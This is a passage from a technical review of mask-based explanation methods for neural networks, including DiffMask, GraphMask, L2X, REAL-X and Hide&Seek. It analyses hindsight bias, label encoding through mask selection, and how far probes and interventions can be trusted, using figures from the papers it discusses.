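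DiffMask's explainer isn't very small by Hewitt and Liang's standard, which weakens one possible defense of the method, that its explainer is small. Each classifier's hidden layer is a quarter the size of the model's hidden state, giving 192 units for the sentiment model and 256 for the question-answering model. Hewitt and Liang call probes with a few hundred hidden units needlessly large because they reached almost the same accuracy with 10. The classifier in DiffMask's appendix also receives the token's original vector at every layer, so it can always identify the word and could memorize a list of words to drop. But it chooses only between keeping and dropping, which leaves less to memorize than a choice among 45 possible tags.

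The way DiffMask multiplies its votes provides a better defence. The classifier at layer 0 is as large as the others and reads only the word's own vector, so it could already have dropped any word that can be dropped because of which word it is. If a word survives layer 0 and disappears at layer 15, something in the states in between must be the reason. Layer 0 therefore works as a built-in control for memorized words, though De Cao and colleagues don't present it as one.

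It does not control for an explainer that uses the hidden states to work out the masks through its own computation. One could test this by training DiffMask's classifiers on the hidden states of a BERT with random weights, while still testing the masks on the trained model. Those states would still carry some context, because even random layers mix information between positions. If the resulting masks were nearly as good, their quality would come mostly from the classifiers' own computation. De Cao and colleagues report no such experiment.

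Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar control to a more recent kind of explainer in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* In these methods, a second language model receives the hidden states of a first and describes them in words. With access to the hidden states, Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of a set of factual questions correctly using one method and 38% using another. It also got 64% with only the original text, so the benchmark could not show that the descriptions contained anything about the first model's computation.

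### Does rerunning the model settle it?

The other reply is that DiffMask, unlike an ordinary probe, is tested on the model itself, because training penalizes the explainer when masking changes the model's output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends this kind of causal test as a complement to probing.

Recent experiments show why such tests are needed. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained linear probes on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during the models' training. The probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first point onward. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing the hidden state in the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing it in random directions. This was a single push at a single layer, so a different intervention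 might have worked.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B by splitting the hidden state into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the model's true-or-false answer in 6% of cases, compared with up to 27% for features that mattered to both the probe and the model. The gap was much narrower, at 8.5% against 12.2%, on statements not used to choose the features. Both papers are preprints, and I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but in both, readable information often had little effect on the output.

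The rerun in DiffMask shows only that the tokens kept by the mask are enough to preserve the answer, which is also true of every mask that erasure returns. This is weaker than the claim about what a layer "knows", because the rerun can't show whether the model detected that the other tokens were redundant or only the explainer did. The rerun would succeed even if the model went on to use those tokens.

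Interventions also become weaker evidence when the learned part is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. A learned map translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Researchers then swap in a variable's value from another input, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With a sufficiently flexible map, it did so 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. DiffMask is far less flexible, since it can only keep a vector or replace it with a shared one. When the ablation gave it more freedom by fitting the baseline vector to one sentence, it passed the rerun with every hidden state removed.

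Some evidence suggests that BERT keeps processing rival answers after it could ignore them. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied integrated gradients to each layer. On questions that begin with "how much" or "how many", the attributions in later layers focused on other numbers in the passage, although the model still answered correctly. DiffMask drops the rival hotel at about the middle of the network. The two results come from different questions and methods, so they don't conflict directly, but the model may still respond to a token at a layer where it no longer needs it. One could test this by changing the hotel's hidden state at layer 16 and measuring whether the scores for "Stanford University" change.

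### Hindsight bias in the upper layers

A linear layer at the top of the question-answering model turns the state at each position into scores for the start and end of the answer. DiffMask's classifier for layer 24 takes the same states as input, so it could learn to keep only the positions with high scores, which would leave only the answer. Exact erasure also returns only the answer for the Broncos question.

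The masks do move in this direction. Removing more than 95% of the tokens leaves fewer than ten from an input of 200. But the masks don't go as far as erasure, which drops the question. De Cao and colleagues report that the most important parts in the end are the answer and the question.

The heatmap for the Broncos example hides much of this change because it averages each token's score over all 25 layers, counting the embedding layer. A name that stays in the mask from layer 0 to layer 14 and then disappears scores 15/25, or 0.6, so it looks fairly important even though the masks for the top ten layers leave it out. The contrast with erasure therefore comes largely from the lower and middle layers, where the explainer has less information. Comparing erasure with the layer-24 mask alone would show how much of the contrast remains.

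It is unclear at which layer the problem would begin. In the masks on hidden states, the number of states that can be removed rises steeply at layers 13 and 14, and De Cao and colleagues suggest that a few states by then contain enough information for the prediction. The rival hotel drops out of the token masks at about the same depth. The model may have just compared the places with the question, and the explainer uses the result of that comparison. Or the model may have already selected "Stanford University", and the explainer removes whatever isn't the answer. The second case would also be hindsight bias, with an answer taken from the middle of the network instead of the end. It could start even lower, since van Aken, Winter and colleagues found in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) that wrong predictions were sometimes recognizable in the hidden states of early layers.

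One could separate these possibilities by training another explainer that receives only the model's final score for each position. If its masks matched those from layer 15, the layer-15 explainer might be using only the answer. If the layer-15 masks kept "practice" and the names of rival places but the answer-only explainer dropped them, the layer-15 states would have to be supplying information beyond the final scores.

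## Graph networks for question answering and semantic roles

Besides the star graphs with coloured edges, Schlichtkrull and colleagues used GraphMask on models for two language tasks. In one of these models, they also removed all the edges from a layer and compared the drop in performance with what several explainers had marked as important. This comparison is the strongest evidence about hindsight bias in a model that was not built to test for it.

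### Masking messages

A graph network gives each node a vector, which every layer updates. For each edge, the layer first computes a message from the vectors of the two nodes and the type of edge between them. Each node then combines its incoming messages, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, to get its new vector. The first layer gives a node information from its neighbours, and the second adds information from their neighbours, so the same edge can carry different information at different layers.

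GraphMask therefore gives every edge a separate mask value at every layer. It replaces each masked message with a baseline vector learned for that layer, as DiffMask does with hidden states. Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace messages instead of deleting edges because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when a node has only a few. A useless edge could then look necessary just because it keeps the number of messages normal.

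For each edge, the explainer normally takes the two node vectors and the message from the unmasked run as input. The question-answering model updates all its nodes with matrix products, and computing a separate message for every pair of nodes would be too slow, so its explainer combines only the two node vectors, with different weights for each type of edge. Training masks the top layer first and then adds the lower layers one at a time.

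### Questions about several documents

Each question in the WikiHop dataset comes with about 14 documents on average and a list of candidate answers. The model, which De Cao, Aziz and Titov published in 2019, has three graph layers and a node for every mention of an entity. Each node's starting vector includes the query. Edges join mentions whose text matches, that occur in the same document, or that refer to the same thing according to a coreference system. A fourth type of edge, "complement", joins any two mentions that have no other edge.

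GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Explainers trained from five random starts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns of the table below show how the kept edges were distributed.

| Type of edge | Share of all edges (%) | Kept, bottom layer (%) | Kept, middle layer (%) | Kept, top layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
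| String match | 8.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Same document | 13.2 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Coreference | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement | 73.5 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |

The model's designers had found that the model did almost as well without coreference edges. GraphMask keeps some of these edges, but only 2.3% of those it keeps also join matching strings, compared with 32.4% of coreference edges in the whole dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer that the model uses coreference only in harder cases, where matching strings is not enough. That would also explain why removing coreference edges made little difference to average accuracy.

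The edges that the mask kept connected the query to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%. The model therefore seems to collect evidence about the candidates it doesn't choose too. A mask fitted with hindsight could leave out most of that evidence, so it is encouraging that this one kept it.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also removed random parts of what GraphMask had kept. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 55.2% when they removed a quarter of the kept edges, to 52.8% when they removed half, to 47.7% when they removed three quarters, and to 45.2% when they removed all of them. The kept edges clearly contribute to accuracy, but a mask with hindsight bias could pass this test too, because any small sufficient subset is fragile in this way. In the invented review, erasure keeps only the word "warm", and deleting it destroys the prediction, although the model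 could do without that word in the full text.

### Removing a whole layer

The layer test measured the model's accuracy after all the edges in one layer were removed. The table compares the results with the importance each explainer gave to the same layer. GraphMask's rows show shares of kept edges, and the other two show shares of the total score.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
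| GraphMask with amortization (%) | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |
| GraphMask without amortization (%) | 0.4 | 8.6 | 91.0 |
| GNNExplainer (%) | 4.3 | 11.9 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients (%) | 11.3 | 33.0 | 55.7 |
| Accuracy without this layer's edges (%) | 33.1 | 41.6 | 52.0 |
| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 25.9 | 17.4 | 7.0 |

GNNExplainer's masks, which are fitted to single graphs, keep almost exclusively top-layer edges, yet the model's performance drops most when the bottom layer is removed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that most of these masks kept only the top-layer edges leading into the predicted answer. This resembles the result of erasure on the Broncos question, which kept little except the answer itself.

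This test has an advantage over checking whether a mask preserves the prediction, because the removal is the same for every question and so can't be fitted to the answer. A per-graph mask can drop the bottom layer because its selection of top-layer edges is also fitted to the answer. When the top layer is left whole, the model often fails without the bottom one. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the bottom layer and that the per-graph masks hide this.

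The size of the loss is less trustworthy. Accuracy was 45.2% with none of the kept edges in any layer, but 33.1% with only the bottom layer's edges removed. The second network does 12.1 points worse even though it has more information. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13.8 points of its 25.9-point drop in accuracy, and the rest must come from disrupting the computation.

A likely cause is the difference in what replaced the removed messages. The first experiment presumably used GraphMask's learned baseline vectors, whereas the second may have just deleted the edges. The paper does not specify which method each experiment used. Repeating the layer test with the baseline vectors, or with messages from a different question, would show whether the bottom layer still matters most.

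Even a cleaner test would compare layers rather than individual edges, so an explainer that chose edges at random, but took half of them from the bottom layer, would agree with it as well as GraphMask does. The number of kept edges is a poor measure of a layer's importance, since one message in the top layer can carry information that dozens of messages collected in lower layers. The bottom layer's high share in GraphMask comes from complement edges. Without them, the bottom layer's share would be 19.7 points and the top layer's 19.6.

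GraphMask also tends to keep more edges at the bottom layer whatever the model does, because the explainer there receives the query and the two mentions but nothing that the model has gathered from the rest of the graph. It therefore has to keep any edge that might be useful. DiffMask kept the 3 at the embedding layer of the digit task for the same reason. If the bottom layer never mattered, even a poorly informed explainer could learn to drop it entirely, so its edges must matter for some questions. The test is strong evidence against the per-graph masks but much weaker evidence that GraphMask picked the right edges.

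Integrated gradients also fails the test, but probably not because of hindsight bias. The method gradually increases the messages of all layers together. While the upper layers' messages are still weak, little of the lower layers' effect reaches the output, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues expect the method to underrate information that travels a long way.

### Semantic roles

Semantic role labelling means finding who did what to whom. In "The committee approved the plan", the predicate "approved" has two arguments, the committee as the approver and the plan as the thing approved. Marcheggiani and Titov's 2017 models pass messages along a syntactic tree, in both directions between each word and the word it depends on. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied one version with a single graph layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, and another with two graph layers and no LSTM.

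| | LSTM and graph layer | Graph layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages kept (%) | 4 | 16 |
| F1, original model | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| F1, masked model | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| F1 without a random quarter of the kept messages | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| F1 with no messages | 63.8 | 56.5 |
| Agreement across five seeds (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Masking changed F1 by −0.62% in the first model and −0.79% in the second. These models also have their own gates, which multiply each message by a number between 0 and 1. To test whether these gate values measure importance, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the mean (0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07). This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%, while GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages and lowered F1 by less than 1%. A low gate value evidently doesn't mean that the model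 can do without a message. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the gates scale messages instead of filtering them. Part of the difference in F1 may again come from the learned baseline vectors, if the messages dropped in the gate test had no such replacement.

In the model with an LSTM, 88% of the kept edges lead to words that the model labels as arguments. This resembles the pattern that was treated as hindsight bias in GNNExplainer's masks. The explainer's mask could still be faithful, because the model labels each word separately and may need no message to leave a word unlabelled. But the LSTM processes the whole sentence before the graph layer starts, and the predicate is marked in the model's input, so the states that the explainer reads may already indicate which words are likely arguments. The explainer could then keep the messages to those words and drop the others without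 any access to later layers. One could test whether the model uses the dropped messages by replacing the messages to an unlabelled word with messages from another sentence. If the word then received a role, the model had been using the original messages.

### Later evaluations

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared GraphMask with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on models that classify papers in citation networks. PGExplainer, like GraphMask, trains one neural network to predict masks for many graphs. One measure was fidelity, the drop in the predicted class's probability after the explanation's edges are removed, averaged over explanations that leave out 50–95% of the edges. On the Cora network with a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), GraphMask scored 0.58, GNNExplainer 0.39 and PGExplainer 0.22. GraphMask had the highest fidelity in five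 of the six reported combinations of citation network and model. The exception was Cora with a graph attention network (GAT), where GraphMask scored 0.23 and GNNExplainer 0.45.

These results, however, are for GraphMask fitted to one prediction at a time. Li and colleagues also tried sharing one explainer across predictions, got worse scores, and left the reason to future work. One possible reason is that their measures give good scores to a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, or whose removal destroys it. A mask fitted to each prediction is less constrained, so it can more easily find such a set, even if the model also relied on other edges. The results support masking each layer separately, but they can't show whether amortization makes explanations more faithful.

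In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) test whether an explanation still works after small changes to the input. They make slightly altered copies of a node and its edges, apply the original node's mask to all of them, and average the difference between masked and unmasked outputs. For GraphMask, they prove that this difference cannot exceed a multiple of the change that dropping the edges causes in the neighbours' vectors. This bound only limits how bad a mask can be. In their experiments on nine datasets, randomly chosen edges did as well as established explainers on this measure, and sometimes better. The result alone doesn't show whether the explainers are poor or the measure fails to distinguish good masks from random ones.

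*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tests eight explainers on ten tasks and recommends avoiding GraphMask, the most negative verdict on the method. The paper's edge pertinence score is the share of steps at which deleting edges in order of importance makes the model's output fall strictly faster than deleting them in random order.

| Task | GraphMask | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
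|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Classifying edges | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Predicting a number for edges | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

A random order should score 0.5, though Nerini and colleagues point out that ties count as failures and can push a score below that. Their library builds on PyTorch Geometric. If they used its GraphMask, which retrains the explainer on every call, they tested neither amortization nor masks for separate layers. Their other measurements are consistent with their having used it, since repeated calls gave different explanations and took 3 to 12 seconds on average. The PyTorch Geometric code also rounds each gate to 0 or 1 before averaging over the layers. In the benchmark's two-layer networks, an edge could then score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so the order of deletion would be largely arbitrary.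 The benchmark is a good reason not to rank edges with that implementation, but it provides little evidence about the method Schlichtkrull and colleagues proposed.

Deleting edges also differs from masking messages. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give the example of a node that averages three messages. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while setting their messages to zero leaves it at 1/3. They used integrated gradients to rank edges separately for each kind of removal, then tested both rankings under both kinds. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and model, each ranking had the larger effect under the removal it was built for. In nine control combinations, where the network adds up its messages, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as theory predicts.

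They did not test GraphMask, but its masks leave the graph intact, so a benchmark that deletes edges from a GCN or GAT may put it at a disadvantage. This probably isn't the main reason for GraphMask's low pertinence, because PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer also masks messages and scored higher on three of the four kinds of task.

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) score explainers without removing anything. They train new networks to concentrate on the nodes an explainer selects, and measure how much this improves accuracy on graphs unlike the training data. The study covers 11,200 trained models and eight explainers. A high score suggests that the explainer found what causes the label in the data. But if the original network had relied on an accidental pattern, a faithful explanation would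 identify that pattern and score badly.

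## Explainers that pass the answer through the mask

Training one explainer on many inputs stops it from tailoring each mask to a single example, but it allows a different failure. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this failure on handwritten digits. They used L2X, a method from 2018, to train an explainer that keeps one pixel of each image and a second network that predicts the digit from that pixel. The second network was right 96.0% of the time, almost as often as a network that received whole images (97.8%). One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit, so the accuracy came from the explainer, which had classified the digit itself and transmitted the class through its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding.

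### Two networks that train together

L2X and a similar method from 2019, INVASE, both train an explainer together with a predictor. The explainer receives the whole input x and returns a mask z. The predictor receives only the masked input x̂ and has to predict y. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average of

log q(y | x̂) − λ · R(z),

where q(y | x̂) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct y, and R(z) is a cost that rises with the number of features kept. INVASE decides on each feature separately and uses the L0 penalty as its cost. L2X has no such cost. The experimenter fixes the number of features in advance, and L2X samples that many from the Concrete distribution.

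DiffMask has a similar objective, but it runs the masked input through the model it is explaining, whose weights stay fixed. The predictor in L2X or INVASE is a new network that learns only from the explainer's masked inputs. The target y can in principle be the output of an existing model, but in the experiments below it is the dataset label, so the explanations show which features indicate the label, not how a particular model reached its prediction.

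### One pixel as a code

A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Choosing one pixel can convey log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The explainer can assign each digit its own pixel position and keep only the pixel at position 8 whenever the image shows an 8. The predictor then only has to learn which digit each position stands for. A similar pair of networks trained on reviews could keep "and" in positive reviews and "but" in negative ones, since a review can contain both words, as in the invented example "slow but warm and funny".

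If the explainer may keep up to two pixels, it can choose from 307,721 masks. That is enough to convey detailed probabilities as well, such as "70% a 4 and 30% a 9".

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version, their Lemma 1. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the cost R rises with every feature kept. At the optimum, the explainer then keeps at most one feature. The proof has three steps:

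1. With D features, there are D masks that keep exactly one. If there are K classes and K ≤ D, each class can have its own mask.
2. The explainer receives the whole input, so it can work out the class and return the matching mask. The predictor then recovers the class with certainty, and no other solution can predict better.
3. A solution that keeps more than one feature therefore gains nothing in prediction and costs more.

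The lemma assumes that the networks can represent the code and that training finds it. Real training may not find it, but a common way of choosing settings makes the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues tried L2X with 1 to 200 pixels and chose the smallest number that kept accuracy within 5% of the full-image network. This method selected the one-pixel code, though it seems a sensible way to get a short explanation.

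### Features that decide which other features matter

A less obvious form of encoding omits one relevant feature but keeps others. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Images of the heart are informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can keep the heart images for one patient and the X-ray for another without keeping the troponin value, because the predictor can infer from the choice of image whether troponin was abnormal.

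Their Lemma 2 covers any label produced by a decision tree whose branches end in distinct sets of features. It compares an explainer that keeps every feature on the path through the tree with one that keeps only the features at the end of the path. Either mask allows the label to be predicted as well as the full input does, since each final set identifies its branch. The second mask is smaller, so it scores better under the objective, and the explanation omits features that only determine which branch is taken.

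### Training the predictor on random masks

Both lemmas depend on a predictor that learns what the explainer's masks mean. Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with 50% probability, regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values that remain. The optimal predictor gives the true probability of y given the values of any subset of features.

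They built EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random masks, to evaluate other methods' explanations. They also built REAL-X, an explanation method that trains its explainer against such a predictor, with an L0 penalty. As a control, they built BASE-X, which optimizes its explainer the same way as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the explainer's own masks.

An older test, ROAR, trains a new network on the masked inputs, so that network can also learn to read the answer from the mask. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports that, for ordinary attribution methods, networks retrained on the masked inputs were far more accurate than the remaining values could account for, which suggests that those masks also carry information.

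The synthetic test had eleven random features. The sign of x₁₁ determined which of two groups of features set the probability of the label. The test used three datasets, each with a different pair of groups, and the table gives the range across them.

| Method | x₁₁ kept (%) | Relevant features kept (%) | Irrelevant share of kept features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3–61.5 | 78.5–81.1 | 19.0–22.0 |
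| INVASE | 37.6–47.2 | 80.4–86.3 | 1.1–3.1 |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0 | 75.6–84.7 | 1.1–1.6 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 93.5–98.4 | 2.6–10.7 |

Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is the most useful because it isolates the effect of the random masks. The masks raise the rate at which x₁₁ is kept from about a third or less to 100%, though REAL-X also keeps more irrelevant features. By Lemma 2, the other methods should never keep x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues attribute the gap between this prediction and the results to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of features, which can make it keep one it doesn't need.

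On the digits, they measured accuracy with each method's own predictor and then with EVAL-X.

| Method | Own predictor (%) | EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's 11.4% is about the accuracy a network would get by always predicting "1", the most common digit in the test set. It is not an exact measure of how well the digit can be predicted from one pixel, because the random masks almost always keep between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels, so EVAL-X never trained on anything like a single pixel. Still, the true accuracy from one pixel must be far below 96%.

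The last experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart. All the methods reached at least 73% accuracy with their own predictors, compared with 78.0% for a network that received the full image. The accuracy of L2X, INVASE and BASE-X fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, little better than guessing, when measured with EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did best, and in their examples it kept regions around the margins of the heart.

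Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the kept regions were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings measure plausibility, which is more relevant here than usual because the question is where an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, which radiologists know.

### Replacing features with random values

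In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) return to training the explainer and predictor together. They try to prevent encoding by replacing a removed feature with its value in a randomly chosen training example, instead of its value in a baseline vector. A removed feature then looks like an ordinary one, and the predictor has no fixed value to recognize. The mask values lie between 0 and 1. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to remove features.

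They also prove a result that is broader than Lemma 2 and applies to any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. For example, x₁₁ matters only through its sign, so the explainer can drop it whenever it is negative, and the predictor can learn that a blank there means "negative". The explainer then selects one fewer feature for half the inputs without making predictions worse, even if both branches use the same other features. In their runs, INVASE kept x₁₁ about 51% of the time, which is close to what this code would produce. But when they made the features correlate, the rate ranged from 6% to 84% across settings, so the close match may be partly luck.

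Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median rate of 100% for x₁₁. The next table compares them on the same three kinds of synthetic data. Each cell gives the percentage of relevant features kept, followed by the share of kept features that are irrelevant.

| Groups of features | Hide&Seek | REAL-X, run by Ellinson and colleagues | REAL-X, run by Jethani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁–x₂ or x₃–x₆ | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 98.4 / 10.7 |
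| x₁–x₂ or x₇–x₁₀ | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 96.7 / 6.3 |
| x₃–x₆ or x₇–x₁₀ | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 93.5 / 2.6 |

Hide&Seek's lead is smaller against the original REAL-X figures. Ellinson and colleagues ran REAL-X with smaller networks, half as many passes over the data and a heavier penalty, which may explain why it did worse for them. Hide&Seek's speed advantage is clearer. It takes 5 seconds per run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and nearly 79 minutes for INVASE.

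They also report that Hide&Seek predicted better than REAL-X and INVASE in all six settings on credit-card records with synthetic labels. When the task was to predict which customers actually defaulted, Hide&Seek scored 0.770, REAL-X 0.756 and INVASE 0.771, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say REAL-X's weaker predictions on the synthetic data are "likely" due to its random masks, because its predictor trains with half the features present and is then given only a few.

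This explanation is good for images but weaker for data with eleven features, which has only 2,048 possible masks. About 11% of random masks keep three features or fewer, and over 500 passes through 10,000 examples, the predictor would train on each mask about 2,400 times. A more likely difficulty, which Ellinson and colleagues also mention, is that one network has to learn to predict from every possible subset. Training REAL-X's predictor on random masks of varied sizes would show how much the shortage of small masks matters.

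### Whether random replacement rules out encoding

Ellinson and colleagues claim that encoding is impossible in an idealized version of Hide&Seek. In this version, the mask either keeps a feature or removes it entirely, and the replacements come from the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. They argue that masked inputs then have the same distribution as real ones, so the predictor cannot detect which features the explainer replaced.

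A counterexample shows that this is not enough. Suppose the input is two fair coin flips and the label is the first flip. The explainer keeps only the second flip when the two match, and otherwise replaces both. The second position shows the label whenever the flips match, and its replacement shows the label half the time when they don't. The predictor can get 75% right from the second position, even though the second flip is independent of the label. All the ideal conditions hold, and the masked inputs have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

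The argument fails because it assumes the kept features are fixed in advance, when the explainer chooses them after receiving the input. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for knockoffs, another kind of replacement they tested, but not for their own claim.

Random replacement does make encoding less rewarding. With a fixed blank, the explainer could keep the first flip only when it is heads, which conveys the label perfectly and keeps half a feature on average. In the counterexample, keeping the same average allows only 75% accuracy. Always keeping the first flip involves no encoding and gives 100%, so a modest penalty favours it. This fits the good results for x₁₁, but those results cover only one form of encoding.

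The practical version also counts a feature as important only if its mask value is above 0.5, so a feature with a mask value of 0.4 would count as unimportant even though 40% of its original value still reached the predictor.

### A definition that does not depend on the predictor

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding without reference to any particular method. Let v be a set of positions, a the values there, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the explainer chose to keep exactly v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if, with probability above zero, it returns a set v and values a such that

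y depends on E_v, given x_v = a.

Learning that the explainer chose these positions changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the values there. In the one-pixel code, if the pixel at the position that stands for 8 is black, that color alone leaves the chance of an 8 at roughly one in ten. Knowing that the explainer chose this pixel makes an 8 nearly certain.

Puli and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the kept values leave it uncertain whether the explainer would choose v, and the choice adds information about the label. An explainer that always keeps the same features cannot be encoding, because its choice is never uncertain.

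Their measure of encoding, ENCODE-METER, is the average mutual information between E_v and y given the kept values. It is zero exactly when the method is not encoding. To estimate it, they train a classifier to predict whether the explainer chose v, once from the kept values alone and once from those values plus the label. The more the label helps, the more the choice reveals. A combined score, STRIPE-X, is

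EVAL-X score − α · ENCODE-METER,

where the EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the correct label. They prove that, with a large enough α, an encoding explanation always scores below a non-encoding one. In their experiments they set α to 20 and treated any score below −0.69 as a sign of encoding, since −0.69 is the score for guessing between two equally common labels.

The penalty is needed because EVAL-X alone can prefer an encoding explanation. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label equals a with 90% probability when c = 1, and equals b with 90% probability when c = 0. If the explainer may keep only one flip, its best choice under EVAL-X is a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Someone who sees only a can expect it to match the label 70% of the time, so the score is

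0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

An explanation that always keeps c scores −0.69. So EVAL-X gives a higher score to the explanation that hides c, even though that explanation uses c to choose what to keep. But with no limit on the number of features, the best EVAL-X score requires keeping c, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score is never encoding.

They found that REAL-X makes this mistake when it is allowed to keep only one part of the input. On simulated data, it hid the deciding feature in at least 80% of inputs. In a second test, each image had four patches, and a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal picture supplied the label. REAL-X kept the correct animal and left out the colour in every image. Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from learning to decode the answer from the explainer's masks, but does not ensure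 that the explanation reveals everything that determined the explainer's choice.

EVAL-X can also be wrong because it is a trained network. In an example constructed by Puli and colleagues, it is falsely certain of one label when it receives one noise feature and of the other label when it receives another. An explainer can then get a perfect score by choosing whichever feature produces the correct label. REAL-X may have had a milder form of this problem on the digits, where accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor but 86.7% with EVAL-X. Both predictors learned from random masks, so part of the difference probably comes from the explainer exploiting its own predictor's errors.

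Written explanations can have the same problem. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to judge short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and list every word it had relied on. A second sentence sometimes told the reader to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well into the range that indicates encoding.

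### What a frozen model prevents

DiffMask explains a model with fixed weights, so the explainer cannot train the model to treat a pixel in one place as meaning 8. This rules out most arbitrary codes. In the sentiment experiment, DiffMask also kept more than half of the tokens, so it had not found anything as compact as L2X's single pixel.

But an explainer can also use the model's existing associations. Puli and colleagues give the example of a review in which "terrible" describes the writer's day and "not great" describes the film. If the explainer can infer that the verdict is negative, it can keep "terrible" and drop the rest. A frozen sentiment model would probably still return "negative" for that word alone, even though it didn't describe the film in the original review.

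DiffMask's baseline vector gives the explainer another way to pass the answer, because the two are trained together. The baseline is shared across reviews, so it cannot simply contain the answer for each one, but it could push the model slightly toward "positive" at every position it fills. The explainer could then remove many words from positive reviews and few from negative ones, so that the number of blanks would determine the verdict. One test would be to fill the kept positions with neutral words while leaving each mask and its baseline vectors unchanged. If the model still returned the original verdicts more often than chance, the pattern of removal would carry information about the answer. Replacing the learned baseline with a different one would be another useful check.

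Puli and colleagues allow y to be a model's output, so their definition can apply to DiffMask. On the digit task, however, it has the awkward result of classifying a right explanation as encoding. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1, the right explanation keeps every 8 and 1 and drops the 3. Someone who knows only the kept digits cannot be sure of the answer, because the missing digit has a 25% chance of being another 1, which would make the counts equal. Knowing that the explainer dropped the digit rules out a 1, since the explainer drops only digits other than 8 and 1.

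To avoid this, the mask would have to keep the 3, as DiffMask does at the embedding layer. This is partly reasonable because the model had to process the 3 to establish that it was neither an 8 nor a 1. But an explanation of what the model counted should leave it out. A blank is harmless if readers know it means "nothing to count here", so a positive ENCODE-METER value for DiffMask would need closer inspection before being treated as a fault.

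### Encoding and hindsight bias

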